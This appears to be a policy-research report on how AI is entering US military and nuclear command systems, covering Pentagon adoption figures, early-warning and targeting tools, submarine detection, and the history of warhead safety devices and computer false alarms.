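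James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal, and that about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. When the second Trump administration began in January 2025, only about 80,000 had used generative AI. One day after Mazol's figures, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure higher than his total, so one of the two was probably out of date or based on a different way of counting users.

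According to Mazol's figures, AI use rose from about 3 per cent to 57 per cent in 20 months. Electric motors in factories covered a similar range between 1899 and 1919. The logistic formula puts the rise from 10 to 90 per cent at less than two years for AI and 28 years for the motors.

The two numbers measure different things, however. Devine's shares show how much of the power driving machines came from electricity, while the Pentagon counts people who have tried a tool, including anyone who used it once to reword an email. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a civilian example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A military figure comparable to Devine's would be the share of staff work that AI does. Mazol's count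 of daily users, about 17 per cent of personnel, suggests only a rough upper limit on how many people depend on it.

Most of the reported uses of AI resemble the motor in the mill's basement, because the staff finish sooner but the documents and their readers stay the same. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that users write memos, make slides and draft award packages with it. Officials also use AI to generate reports for Congress, according to Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

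The Pentagon also shows some signs of reorganising. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that personnel had built more than 100,000 AI agents by the summer, and that the department was testing agents that do part of the paperwork for approving new software. The approval process is a safeguard that determines which programs may run on military networks, so this pilot changes how the military checks software as well as how it writes documents. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that the department was reconsidering how it fits agents into its work.

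In nuclear command, giving staff access to AI is easier to reverse than reorganising work around it. While staff use a tool alongside their old procedures, they can stop using it at short notice. A factory built for unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, had no shafts to go back to. Similarly, if software replaced the analysts at a warning centre, a government that later wanted to exclude AI would first have to recruit and train analysts again.

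The Pentagon also plans to put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which protect its most sensitive information, Mazol said. That would bring language models closer to people who do nuclear work, though it would not by itself give the models any part in a launch decision. A shortage of computing capacity may slow the spread of AI, much as missing power lines once slowed the spread of electricity. Stanley told the same conference that "AI is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there was not enough computing capacity. Adding a product to the portal can also take months. In February the Pentagon announced its agreement to add ChatGPT, and Harper dates the addition to August.

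### Slow adoption where errors are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. In most of these, organisations still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

A program that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the danger of adopting AI faster. It performed well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis, which would not be available when a hospital needed a prediction.

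Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the general pattern to a feedback loop in which developers release a system, see where it fails and improve it. A program can teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades because each round of road testing had to be safe. By the same logic, advice on whether to launch nuclear weapons is likely to be among the last uses of AI to mature, since nobody can run even one realistic trial.

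Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". Part of their argument depends on outside pressure. Regulators can keep an unsafe medical device off the market, and a self-driving car company that causes accidents can lose its licence. Armed forces, however, keep many failures secret and usually approve their own systems, so much of this outside enforcement does not apply to nuclear command, even though the technical reasons for caution do.

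The speed of military AI adoption in 2026 is the main evidence against the argument that adoption will be slow. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy aims to remove bureaucratic barriers, which are among the obstacles that argument relies on. The strategy covers office work, intelligence and warfighting. Smith reports that warfighting is the main focus and that leaders hope to make decisions faster. According to Harper, more than 100,000 people now use the Maven Smart System, the command software that grew out of Project Maven.

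AI agents have also become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evidence is mounting that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. They also point out that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, agrees that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but objects that Kapoor and Narayanan use this slowness to play down AI's impact.

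Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their view, and their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes pieces from 2026 that apply it to legal services and software engineering. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, also sees little change so far outside the industry, calling AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and suggesting that the full transformation could take a century.

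Most of the Pentagon's rapid adoption is in office work, where a bad draft wastes a few minutes, so it is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Maven is a harder case for them because mistakes in military operations can kill people, although the number of users does not show how much commanders rely on its results. The events of 2026 refute any general claim that a large military needs decades to get a new technology to most of its people. A government that wants to keep AI out of launch decisions cannot rely on slow adoption and would have to make and enforce a rule.

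### Where the comparison fails

The differences between AI and electricity make such a rule easier to justify than a rule against electricity would be, but harder to enforce.

A modern command centre cannot work without electricity. AI produces judgements, such as an estimate that an object is a missile, which people can still make themselves. Excluding AI from a launch decision is therefore far less disruptive than excluding electricity would be, at least while people with the necessary skills remain in their posts. Enforcing that exclusion is difficult because a language model's assessment may look just like an officer's, whereas an inspector can find an electric cable.

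Current is also standardised and predictable. Once the US military had accepted alternating current, it could use the same equipment and expertise as civilian industry, and an engineer can calculate in advance what a motor will do at a given voltage. AI has no equivalent. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues have proposed that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability lags behind. An agent that is right nine times out of ten could still be unsuitable for a task if nobody can tell beforehand which answer will be wrong. This makes it easier to defend keeping AI out of nuclear decisions. The "never" half of always/never requires an extremely low risk of error, and an officer who has to approve a system can refuse if its developer cannot show how often it fails.

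Unlike an electric motor, which an adversary can cut off from power but not mislead, AI can be open to deception through forged documents, altered images or false sensor data. An enemy would have every reason to try this in a crisis. This is another argument for keeping AI out of nuclear decisions, though the history of radio suggests that it may not be decisive. Radio was open to jamming and interception from its first years in combat, and its users suffered badly for it at Tannenberg. Militaries responded with better encryption and training and kept using it. If AI proves useful enough, commanders may likewise use it and try to manage the risk of deception.

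AI changes more often than electrical equipment. A motor that passed inspection would behave much the same for years, but a new version of a language model can answer the same question differently, so testers have to start again. This is a reason to keep AI out of systems that need strict certification, such as those that carry launch orders, because a model may be obsolete before its tests are complete. Frequent change also makes AI harder to control where it is already in use. If a military buys a program only to summarise reports, an update can add the ability to rank options, and the office that approved the purchase may never review the change.

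The two technologies also differ in who supplies them. Armed forces relied on civilian electrical companies, but they could also generate their own current, and warships carried dynamos. The Pentagon had its own language models, some from the Air Force's research laboratory, but its main portal now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which all belong to private companies. A defence official quoted by BGR called the portal "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

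Having few suppliers makes exclusion easier in one respect, since a government would have only a few companies to regulate, and each could write limits on nuclear use into its contracts. But many offices may then depend on the same model. If an intelligence analyst and a war planner each asked it about the same foreign military exercise, and it made the same mistake for both, their reports would agree, and a commander might take the agreement as confirmation. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault disables or misleads several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A power cut can also disable many systems together, but the people affected notice immediately and can switch to generators.

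## How AI enters nuclear forces

No nuclear-armed state publishes a full list of the AI in its nuclear forces. The evidence comes from speeches, testimony, contract notices and interviews, and most of it concerns the United States. AI can enter nuclear forces through new equipment for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), tools built for conventional war, shared networks, office software and cyber defence. US commanders have publicly described machine learning in use inside NC3 only for cyber defence.

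### Replacing old equipment

Davis, who heads Air Force Global Strike Command, told senators in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (2026) that the president relies on NC3 systems with a "Cold War-era architecture". The command runs the US bombers and land-based missiles. It is also responsible for 68 per cent of US nuclear command and control systems, according to *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025), Correll's written answers to the Senate before he took over STRATCOM.

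In *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*, Cotton (2024) said STRATCOM was moving NC3 from the old equipment to modern computers and networks, hardening them against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and paying for secure cloud computing for its most important programs. It was also developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations where time is short.

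New equipment can make AI easier to add later, even if it contains none itself. A machine learning program needs data it can read, enough computing power, and a way for engineers to install new versions. Cotton complained that STRATCOM's data came in incompatible formats and that staff still typed much of it in by hand, which the military calls "hand-jamming". Once the data are in one modern system, adding software that ranks or summarises them is much easier. In the comparison with electricity, this is like connecting a factory to the power line before anyone has ordered the motors.

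Davis described the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System as an upgrade that merges several old mission-planning systems into one tool, which planners can use together in real time. He did not mention any AI in it, but AI would be easier to add to one modern tool than to several old ones.

### Tools from conventional war

During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which Agahi reports made targeting much faster. B-2 and B-52 bombers, which can also carry nuclear weapons, flew in the same campaign, though this does not show that AI chose any of their targets. Units with a nuclear role have now fought in a war in which AI helped with targeting, and their staffs may come to expect similar help in other work.

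Agahi also describes a strike in such a campaign that hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. Nuclear planners who rely on such assessments face the same danger.

Almost a year before Shanahan wrote about this indirect route, Cotton of STRATCOM asked for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another.

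### Shared networks

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, so that a Navy radar, for example, could pass a target to an Army missile battery. The Pentagon's summary of the strategy, published in March 2022, lists integrating nuclear command with JADC2 as one of five lines of effort. Nuclear and conventional command already share some satellites and sensors, and commanders increasingly plan for wars that are partly conventional and partly nuclear. Correll promised to keep revising STRATCOM's plans to integrate nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities. Cotton wanted agencies to treat their data as "communal assets" that flow freely between systems.

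Someone has to carry a result between separate networks, and that person may ask where it came from. On a shared network, the result can arrive automatically, with no sign that AI produced it.

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, could create such a connection. Correll said that STRATCOM and US Space Command were working together on its requirements, including those for missile warning and attack assessment. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says that missile defences, tracking satellites and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to cope with fast, manoeuvring missiles. It plans to demonstrate interceptors in orbit by 2028.

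Militaries have good reason to automate missile defence, because an interceptor that launches a minute late may miss. Nuclear warning allows more time, and people assess the data. If both use the same AI-processed tracking data, nuclear warning could end up relying on software that engineers designed for the faster job.

Correll also wants to add "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system. These could give analysts more independent evidence of an attack, but analysts would need more software to combine it, and that software could become a source of common-mode failure.

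### Office software and cyber defence

Staff in nuclear forces also write memos, keep schedules and track spare parts. Some may use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal for these tasks, but the number who do is not public.

Davis gave one example of how new software gets into a nuclear unit. Global Strike Command teaches some of its personnel to write code, and a graduate of the course built the Nuclear Operations Centralized System, a single program that replaced a large collection of outdated trackers and saves more than 10,000 working hours a year. Davis did not describe it as AI. Programs like this start with one person's local problem, well below the level at which leaders debate nuclear policy. Language models can now write much of the code, so there will probably be more of them.

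Cyber defence is AI's most direct route into NC3. Davis said his command was using machine learning to detect and defend against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic until it stops working. Such a program typically learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic deviates from it. Correll reported "tremendous strides" in NC3 cybersecurity over two years, partly because Congress had funded it specifically.

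Detecting attacks on computer networks is an easier job for AI than most in nuclear command. Networks produce vast amounts of ordinary traffic to learn from, attacks can move faster than people can read the records, and the program does not have to judge what a foreign government intends. The program counts as support work as long as it only raises alarms. If it could also block traffic by itself, a false alarm might delay a genuine launch order, which would violate the "always" half of always/never. Davis promised that a human would always be in control, but he did not discuss whether software may cut a connection without human approval.

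### What each function uses

The public evidence about US nuclear forces differs a great deal between functions.

| Function | Main public evidence | State of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predictive maintenance for the B-1B, a bomber that no longer has a nuclear role | In fielding for a conventional aircraft |
| Planning | One new tool to replace several older ones | New software on the way; any AI in it unknown |
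| Intelligence | AI analysis and target identification in the Iran war | Fielded for conventional war; effect on nuclear staffs likely but undocumented |
| Early warning | Software to reject false missile tracks and combine sensor data | In development or sought |
| Communications | Machine learning that detects network intrusions | In use for cyber defence; no known use in sending orders |
| Option generation | Decision-support tools that Cotton announced in 2024 | In development; any use for nuclear options unknown |
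| Launch | None | No known use; US policy forbids it |

The Air Force is introducing "digital twins" of the B-1B, computer models that help engineers predict which parts will wear out. Nuclear forces need such help at least as much. The Minuteman III missile has been on alert for 55 years, and Davis counted 410 risks from its ageing parts. But engineers may predict that a part will wear out and still be unable to replace it because nobody makes it any more. In the 2025 financial year, mechanics spent 13,800 hours taking parts from some B-52s to repair others, mostly because of shortages. Better forecasting would only partly relieve these shortages. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable, with little risk, in another kind of support work, the design and safety of warheads.

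The most specific plans are for early warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for a tool that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the tool should show results from new data within five seconds, and preferably within two. It would attach a confidence score to each alert. The military could set it up so that an analyst checks the alerts, a person supervises and can step in, or other machines act on the alerts automatically.

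The notice covers missile defence in general, and it is unclear whether nuclear warning teams would use the tool. The requested speed matters more for interceptors than for nuclear warning. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, the warning teams take about three minutes to assess the data, so saving a few seconds at the start would give the president hardly any more time. Reducing false alarms would help nuclear warning more.

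Agahi describes two further proposals with that aim. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, although a new type of missile would have no record to match. It could also look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Neither check would necessarily have caught the 1979 training tape, because it imitated a real attack and no sensor had failed.

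The biggest gap in the public record is how AI would be used to generate options. In November 2024 Cotton said he wanted AI to process the vast amounts of data related to US nuclear weapons, but that people would decide what to do with the weapons (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*). That leaves open how much AI would shape the options those people choose from. A tool that shows which bombers are ready to fly and one that recommends a target both help with options, but the second has far more influence on the decision.

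Correll's statements do not settle whether NC3 uses AI. Before he took command, the Senate committee asked him 120 questions, and he mentioned AI in only two answers, one about a tool for mapping the electromagnetic spectrum and the other about training senior leaders to understand the technology. The committee did not ask about AI in NC3, so the omission is weak evidence that there was none. Once in command, he spoke of turning "data advantage" into "decision advantage" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, 2025).

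By August 2026 he was listing the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's main tasks, alongside NC3 modernisation, according to *STRATCOM* (Salem, 2026). But the two may be separate projects. Neither Correll's written answers nor Davis's testimony mentions the decision-support tools that Cotton announced, so outsiders cannot tell whether STRATCOM finished them, dropped them or uses them only for conventional planning.

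### Other nuclear-armed states

Far less is public about the other nuclear-armed states, and most of it consists of promises. According to The Washington Times (2024), Cotton said in August 2024 that US strategic forces prohibit the use of AI to authorise nuclear operations, but that China and Russia might not prohibit it. Three months later China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not disclose in the agreement what AI it uses in early warning, intelligence or planning.

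Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, was designed in the Soviet era, long before modern machine learning, so it is poor evidence of what Russia is doing with AI now. In 2022, Britain and France made the same promise of human control as the United States, in a joint paper that, as Shanahan points out, did not mention AI. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel disclose even less, and Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

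Shanahan also says that some of these countries separate nuclear from other military systems less clearly than the United States does. AI bought for conventional forces could reach nuclear staffs more easily there, perhaps without the government noticing. Foreign governments would find it even harder to tell whether this had happened. Shanahan warns that merely appearing to put AI into nuclear command could be destabilising, and a government that says nothing does little to correct that impression.

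### What pushes AI in and what holds it back

The usual argument for AI in nuclear forces starts with the volume of data. *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's report of Cotton's speech, mentions an "overwhelming flow" of data from sensors. Every new satellite adds to it, and the number of analysts does not grow as fast.

New weapons may also shorten warning time. In September 2025 China showed the DF-5C, a missile that Davis said might be able to put a warhead into partial orbit and attack from an unexpected direction. If fewer sensors were watching that approach, warning teams would have less time and poorer data, which would make software that assesses the data faster more attractive.

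Competition adds to the pressure. Cotton said that the United States was ahead of its adversaries in AI and had to extend its lead. He could not expect those adversaries to reveal their progress, so even a real lead would offer little reassurance.

A shortage of staff makes software that does some of the work attractive, but it also makes AI harder to introduce. The ten nuclear career fields that Davis watches most closely had on average only 80 per cent of the staff they needed, partly because Congress had recently funded new posts. Introducing AI takes specialists, and Cotton admitted that the military cannot match industry salaries. The US Army had the same problem with electricians before the First World War.

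Nuclear certification strongly limits how quickly AI can enter nuclear forces. Before these forces can use a piece of equipment with their weapons, the military must establish that it is safe and reliable enough for the job. This requirement covers much more than warheads and launch computers. Davis's testimony listed the certification of a new vehicle for transporting missile payloads as a milestone, and a recent review of his command's certified equipment covered more than 4,200 items. Since even a transport vehicle must be certified, the military will probably examine a program that helps to interpret an attack rigorously.

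Ordinary military software also needs an "authority to operate", a formal approval that it is secure enough for its network. Cotton said the long wait for this approval was one of the things holding STRATCOM back. Secrecy slows the work further, because agencies guard their data and few AI developers are cleared to see how nuclear forces operate. Isabelle Williams writes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

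AI projects also have to compete with other nuclear work for money and attention. In *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, told Schneider that people who work on nuclear weapons would ask why they should take on AI when they already had so many other problems, such as delays to new weapons and disagreement over how many the country needs. The United States is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers at the same time, and a delay to any of them is more visible than the lack of an AI tool.

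Some officers still doubt that AI belongs in nuclear command at all. In Air University's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, a missile wing and Global Strike Command's intelligence staff ask researchers to examine the opportunities and risks, and to identify where else AI could be used safely if it should stay out of nuclear command.

These constraints work best on certified equipment inside NC3. They have much less effect on intelligence databases, conventional targeting programs or chatbots on office computers. AI is therefore likely to spread through the systems around nuclear command well before it has much of a role inside it.

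### A back seat or rapid entry?

In June 2026, War on the Rocks asked Paul Scharre and Michael Depp what had changed since they wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024. Scharre and Depp (2026) answered that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" for the Department of Defense. Work continued in some areas, such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

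Others describe faster adoption. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in September that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* predicts that the AI used in the Iran war will spread to the nuclear arsenal.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. War on the Rocks addressed whether nuclear AI was a Pentagon priority, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative covered everything that might influence a nuclear decision. On the narrower question, the evidence favours Scharre and Depp. The Nuclear Threat Initiative names functions rather than particular nuclear systems, and it relies heavily on what armed forces have done in Ukraine and Iran.

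But two of the areas in which Scharre and Depp see the Pentagon moving fastest, planning and intelligence analysis, are close to the ones that worry the Nuclear Threat Initiative. AI can be a low priority for nuclear programmes and still reach nuclear staffs through programmes elsewhere in the military. The low priority may make its spread harder to control, because fewer nuclear specialists will be looking for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to look for it through regular independent safety reviews.

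### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI can change nuclear decisions even if no state puts it into NC3. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Silos are fixed and easy to find, so the ability to retaliate rests largely on submarines hidden at sea and mobile missiles carried on trucks. If a rival could find all these submarines and missiles, it might hope to destroy them before they were used. Shanahan considers the widespread use of AI to track nuclear forces "especially destabilizing" because it could make striking first more attractive.

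The ability to target a mobile missile depends heavily on how quickly the searcher can process satellite images. A missile truck that drives off at speed v as a satellite photographs it could be anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)² after time t. At 60 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 11,300 square kilometres after an hour but only 79 after five minutes. Roads and terrain narrow the search further. If an analyst takes an hour to find the truck in the image, its location is probably out of date, while software that finds it within minutes could give an attacker a usable target. The attacker would also need frequent new images to keep tracking the truck, so AI helps most when there are many satellites.

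Submarines are hard to find because water blocks light and most radio waves. A searcher has to pick out faint sounds and other traces in a noisy ocean, and machine learning may improve this kind of pattern-finding. Finding every submarine is harder when the fleet is larger. If a searcher has a probability p of finding each submarine, independently of the others, the probability of finding all n is pⁿ. With eight submarines at sea and an even chance of finding each one, the searcher would find them all about 0.4 per cent of the time. If p rose to 90 per cent, the figure would be 43 per cent.

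Britain and France each aim to keep at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. When only one is out, n is 1, so any improvement in detection directly reduces its safety. Large fleets may also be less safe than the formula implies, because a technique that finds one submarine may work on all the others of the same design. Even after finding every submarine, an attacker would still have to destroy them all at nearly the same time.

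Shanahan and Schneider's guests think submarines may one day be unable to hide in the ocean, but governments have to consider that possibility now. According to Salem, Correll said at STRATCOM's symposium in August that current decisions about the US deterrent would have to serve for 50 to 70 years. A navy that orders a submarine today is assuming it will still be able to hide from the sensors and software of the 2070s.

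A government that loses confidence that its weapons will stay hidden might build more of them, move them more often or plan to launch sooner after a warning. Launching sooner would give its leaders less time to find out that an alarm was false, and would strengthen the case for AI in early warning. One country's AI for finding submarines could therefore lead another to bring AI closer to its own launch decision.

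### Left of launch

"Left of launch" is the military term for stopping a missile before it takes off, because everything before the launch is to its left on a timeline. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a more affordable approach to missile defence. The magazine says such methods worked against North Korean missile tests during the Obama administration.

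Five years later, a US missile defence review counted attacks on an enemy's missiles as defence, along with interceptors and passive protection. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept that it was defensive.

AI can help predict a launch and find targets. Rhombus Power, a US company with a $200 million Air Force contract, sells software that forecasts military events from large amounts of data. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than US national security agencies did. According to The New Republic, one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

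That is a success rate of 78 per cent, with around 19 wrong predictions a day. The average also mixes hard forecasts with easy ones, such as the prediction that a missile base will stay quiet tomorrow, which is almost always right. A president considering a strike would need to know how often the software is right when it predicts an imminent nuclear launch, but there is no record of such launches to calculate this from.

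A mistaken prediction of a launch is also harder to catch than a mistaken detection of one. Before a launch, there is no missile for a second sensor to look for, so dual phenomenology offers no protection. Attacking the launchers would also destroy much of the evidence that the prediction was wrong.

Better information can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that their software helped defuse a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases, which could have looked like nuclear preparations, was something else. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, since leaders have less reason to fear a rival's missiles when they can see that the missiles aren't moving.

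The rival may find this less reassuring. In the 2026 war, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and many of its senior commanders and severely damaged its missile production. Leaders of a nuclear-armed state could conclude that a conventional attack with similar intelligence might kill them before they could order retaliation. They might then put their forces on higher alert, or allow officers to launch without their order. A rule that kept AI out of every NC3 system would not prevent this, because the prediction would come from software outside NC3 and conventional forces would carry out the strike. The leaders of the country under attack would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

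## How electricity, computers and networks were admitted to nuclear systems

Nuclear weapons have used electricity since 1945, but for almost half a century US engineers have built warheads with a compartment that keeps electricity out until someone deliberately arms the weapon. Computers and networks entered nuclear forces under looser restrictions and caused several false alarms. These three cases test whether a military can adopt a general-purpose technology almost everywhere and still keep it out of one place.

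### Stray current and the bomb

A warhead needs electricity to fire its detonators, which set off chemical explosives around the nuclear material. In early bombs, the main protection against accidents was to store that material separately. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in safety, because the weapon did not exist until a crew put it together, often in an aircraft on the way to the target. Before assembly, stray current could at worst set off the chemical explosives.

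Fear of a surprise attack made it impractical to assemble warheads at the last minute, so from the late 1950s the United States sealed the nuclear material inside them and relied on switches to keep current from the detonators. Many of these switches had a small motor that ran on 28 volts from the aircraft. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a loose wire or a short circuit in a crash could supply the same voltage. A crew member could also turn the switch on by bumping the control or playing with it when bored.

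In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One came down on its parachute, as if released on purpose. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and safety parts of US warheads, later wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He added that other aircraft had flown with the switch turned on because of shorted wires or human error.

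Other accidents exposed weapons to conditions that nobody had designed for. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes a bomber that slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana in 1964 and caught fire, exposing its five weapons to extreme cold and intense heat together. B-52 crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material over a wide area. US nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

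In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set the maximum acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any single accident. An earlier Defense Department study had put the acceptable chance for atomic bombs at one in 125 every year.

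Sandia's engineers then found they could not tell whether existing weapons met the limits. Their calculations assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. But in tests, circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched. The engineers displayed the scorched parts in a "burned board room" for visiting officials.

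### A compartment closed to current

The design that Sandia had developed by 1972 was meant to keep a weapon safe in any accident, including those its designers never considered (Donnell 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*).

The parts critical for detonation sit in an "exclusion region", a compartment whose barriers block electrical and other energy. The weapon could not work if the compartment were completely sealed, so the barriers have openings, and a "strong link" guards each path through them.

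A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that lets energy through only after it receives a "unique signal", a pattern of pulses that a crash, a fire or the aircraft's own wiring is extremely unlikely to produce. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares it to a vault whose doors open only to the right signals. The pattern often has 24 steps, and two separate motors or solenoids drive the switch. If either one can drive each step, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns. Most strong links allow only one attempt and lock after a wrong step. The weapon does not contain the pattern until the aircraft or missile crew arms it.

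A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the barrier and the strong links. The weapon therefore also has a "weak link", a part that it needs in order to detonate and that is designed to fail early. This is often a capacitor made with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. A jet-fuel fire ruins the capacitor before the barrier gives way, and after that current can enter without causing a nuclear explosion. Wolfgang compares this to a fire sprinkler, in which a small tube melts long before the steel around it.

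Weapons typically have two strong links in a row. One responds to a code from the operator and the other to the conditions of a proper flight. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a report to Congress, an expert panel put the chance that an accident defeats a single strong link at less than one in a thousand. If p is that chance and the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

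p × p = 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million

which is Walske's limit for an accident. The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose that one failure in a hundred has a cause that also defeats the other link. The chance of losing both is then about 0.01p + p², or 11 in a million, which is eleven times the limit. Engineers therefore use two different mechanisms, so that a common-mode failure is less likely.

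Splitting the job in two also makes testing possible. If a device has a failure rate of p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device fails less than once in a thousand uses, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. For one in a million, they would need about three million tests, which would require far more parts than any weapons programme would produce.

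Unlike strong links, which protect against accidents, the permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation. Sandia National Laboratories' *A History of Exceptional Service in the National Interest* dates its introduction to 1960. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the lock needs two different codes at nearly the same time, so that no one can arm a weapon alone. It would stop a computer program as well as a rogue officer, unless someone had given the program the codes.

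The new safety system took a long time to reach the weapons. The first warheads with it entered the stockpile in 1977, and by 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had it. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire or crash could set off the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert. The Pentagon took it off those bombers in June 1990, after the concern became public. Plummer and Greenwood report that the oldest weapons still had no strong links of this kind in 1998, thirty years after Walske's letter, partly because there was no room for them inside.

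Weaver blames the delay in fitting the new system to existing weapons on overconfidence, cost and the always/never problem, which is that a weapon must always work when a president orders its use but never detonate otherwise. Each safety device adds a part that can fail when the weapon is meant to work, and the Army had objected to an extra switch for that reason in the 1950s. Drell and colleagues saw no technical reason for the delay.

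### Computers in missile warning

Computers came into missile warning because much of the work is calculation. The first US radar network for detecting long-range missiles, with sites in Greenland, Alaska and Britain, gave about 15 minutes' warning, a rough count of the warheads and an estimate of where and when they would land. Working this out by hand would have taken most of the 15 minutes. By 1981 NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. Another computer system, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), has been fully operational since 1968 and sends launch messages and targeting information to Air Force units.

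The best-known US false alarms started at different points between the sensor and the screen.

| Date | Cause | Duration | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A radar picked up echoes from the moon | Not given in the official history | The system predicted no impact points, and commanders treated the alarm as false |
| 9 November 1979 | A simulated attack reached the live warning display | Under 6 minutes until officers judged it false | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
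| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false numbers into messages | About 33 minutes | NORAD's sensors had detected nothing |
| 6 June 1980 | The same fault, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it | 17 minutes | NORAD again reported no attack |

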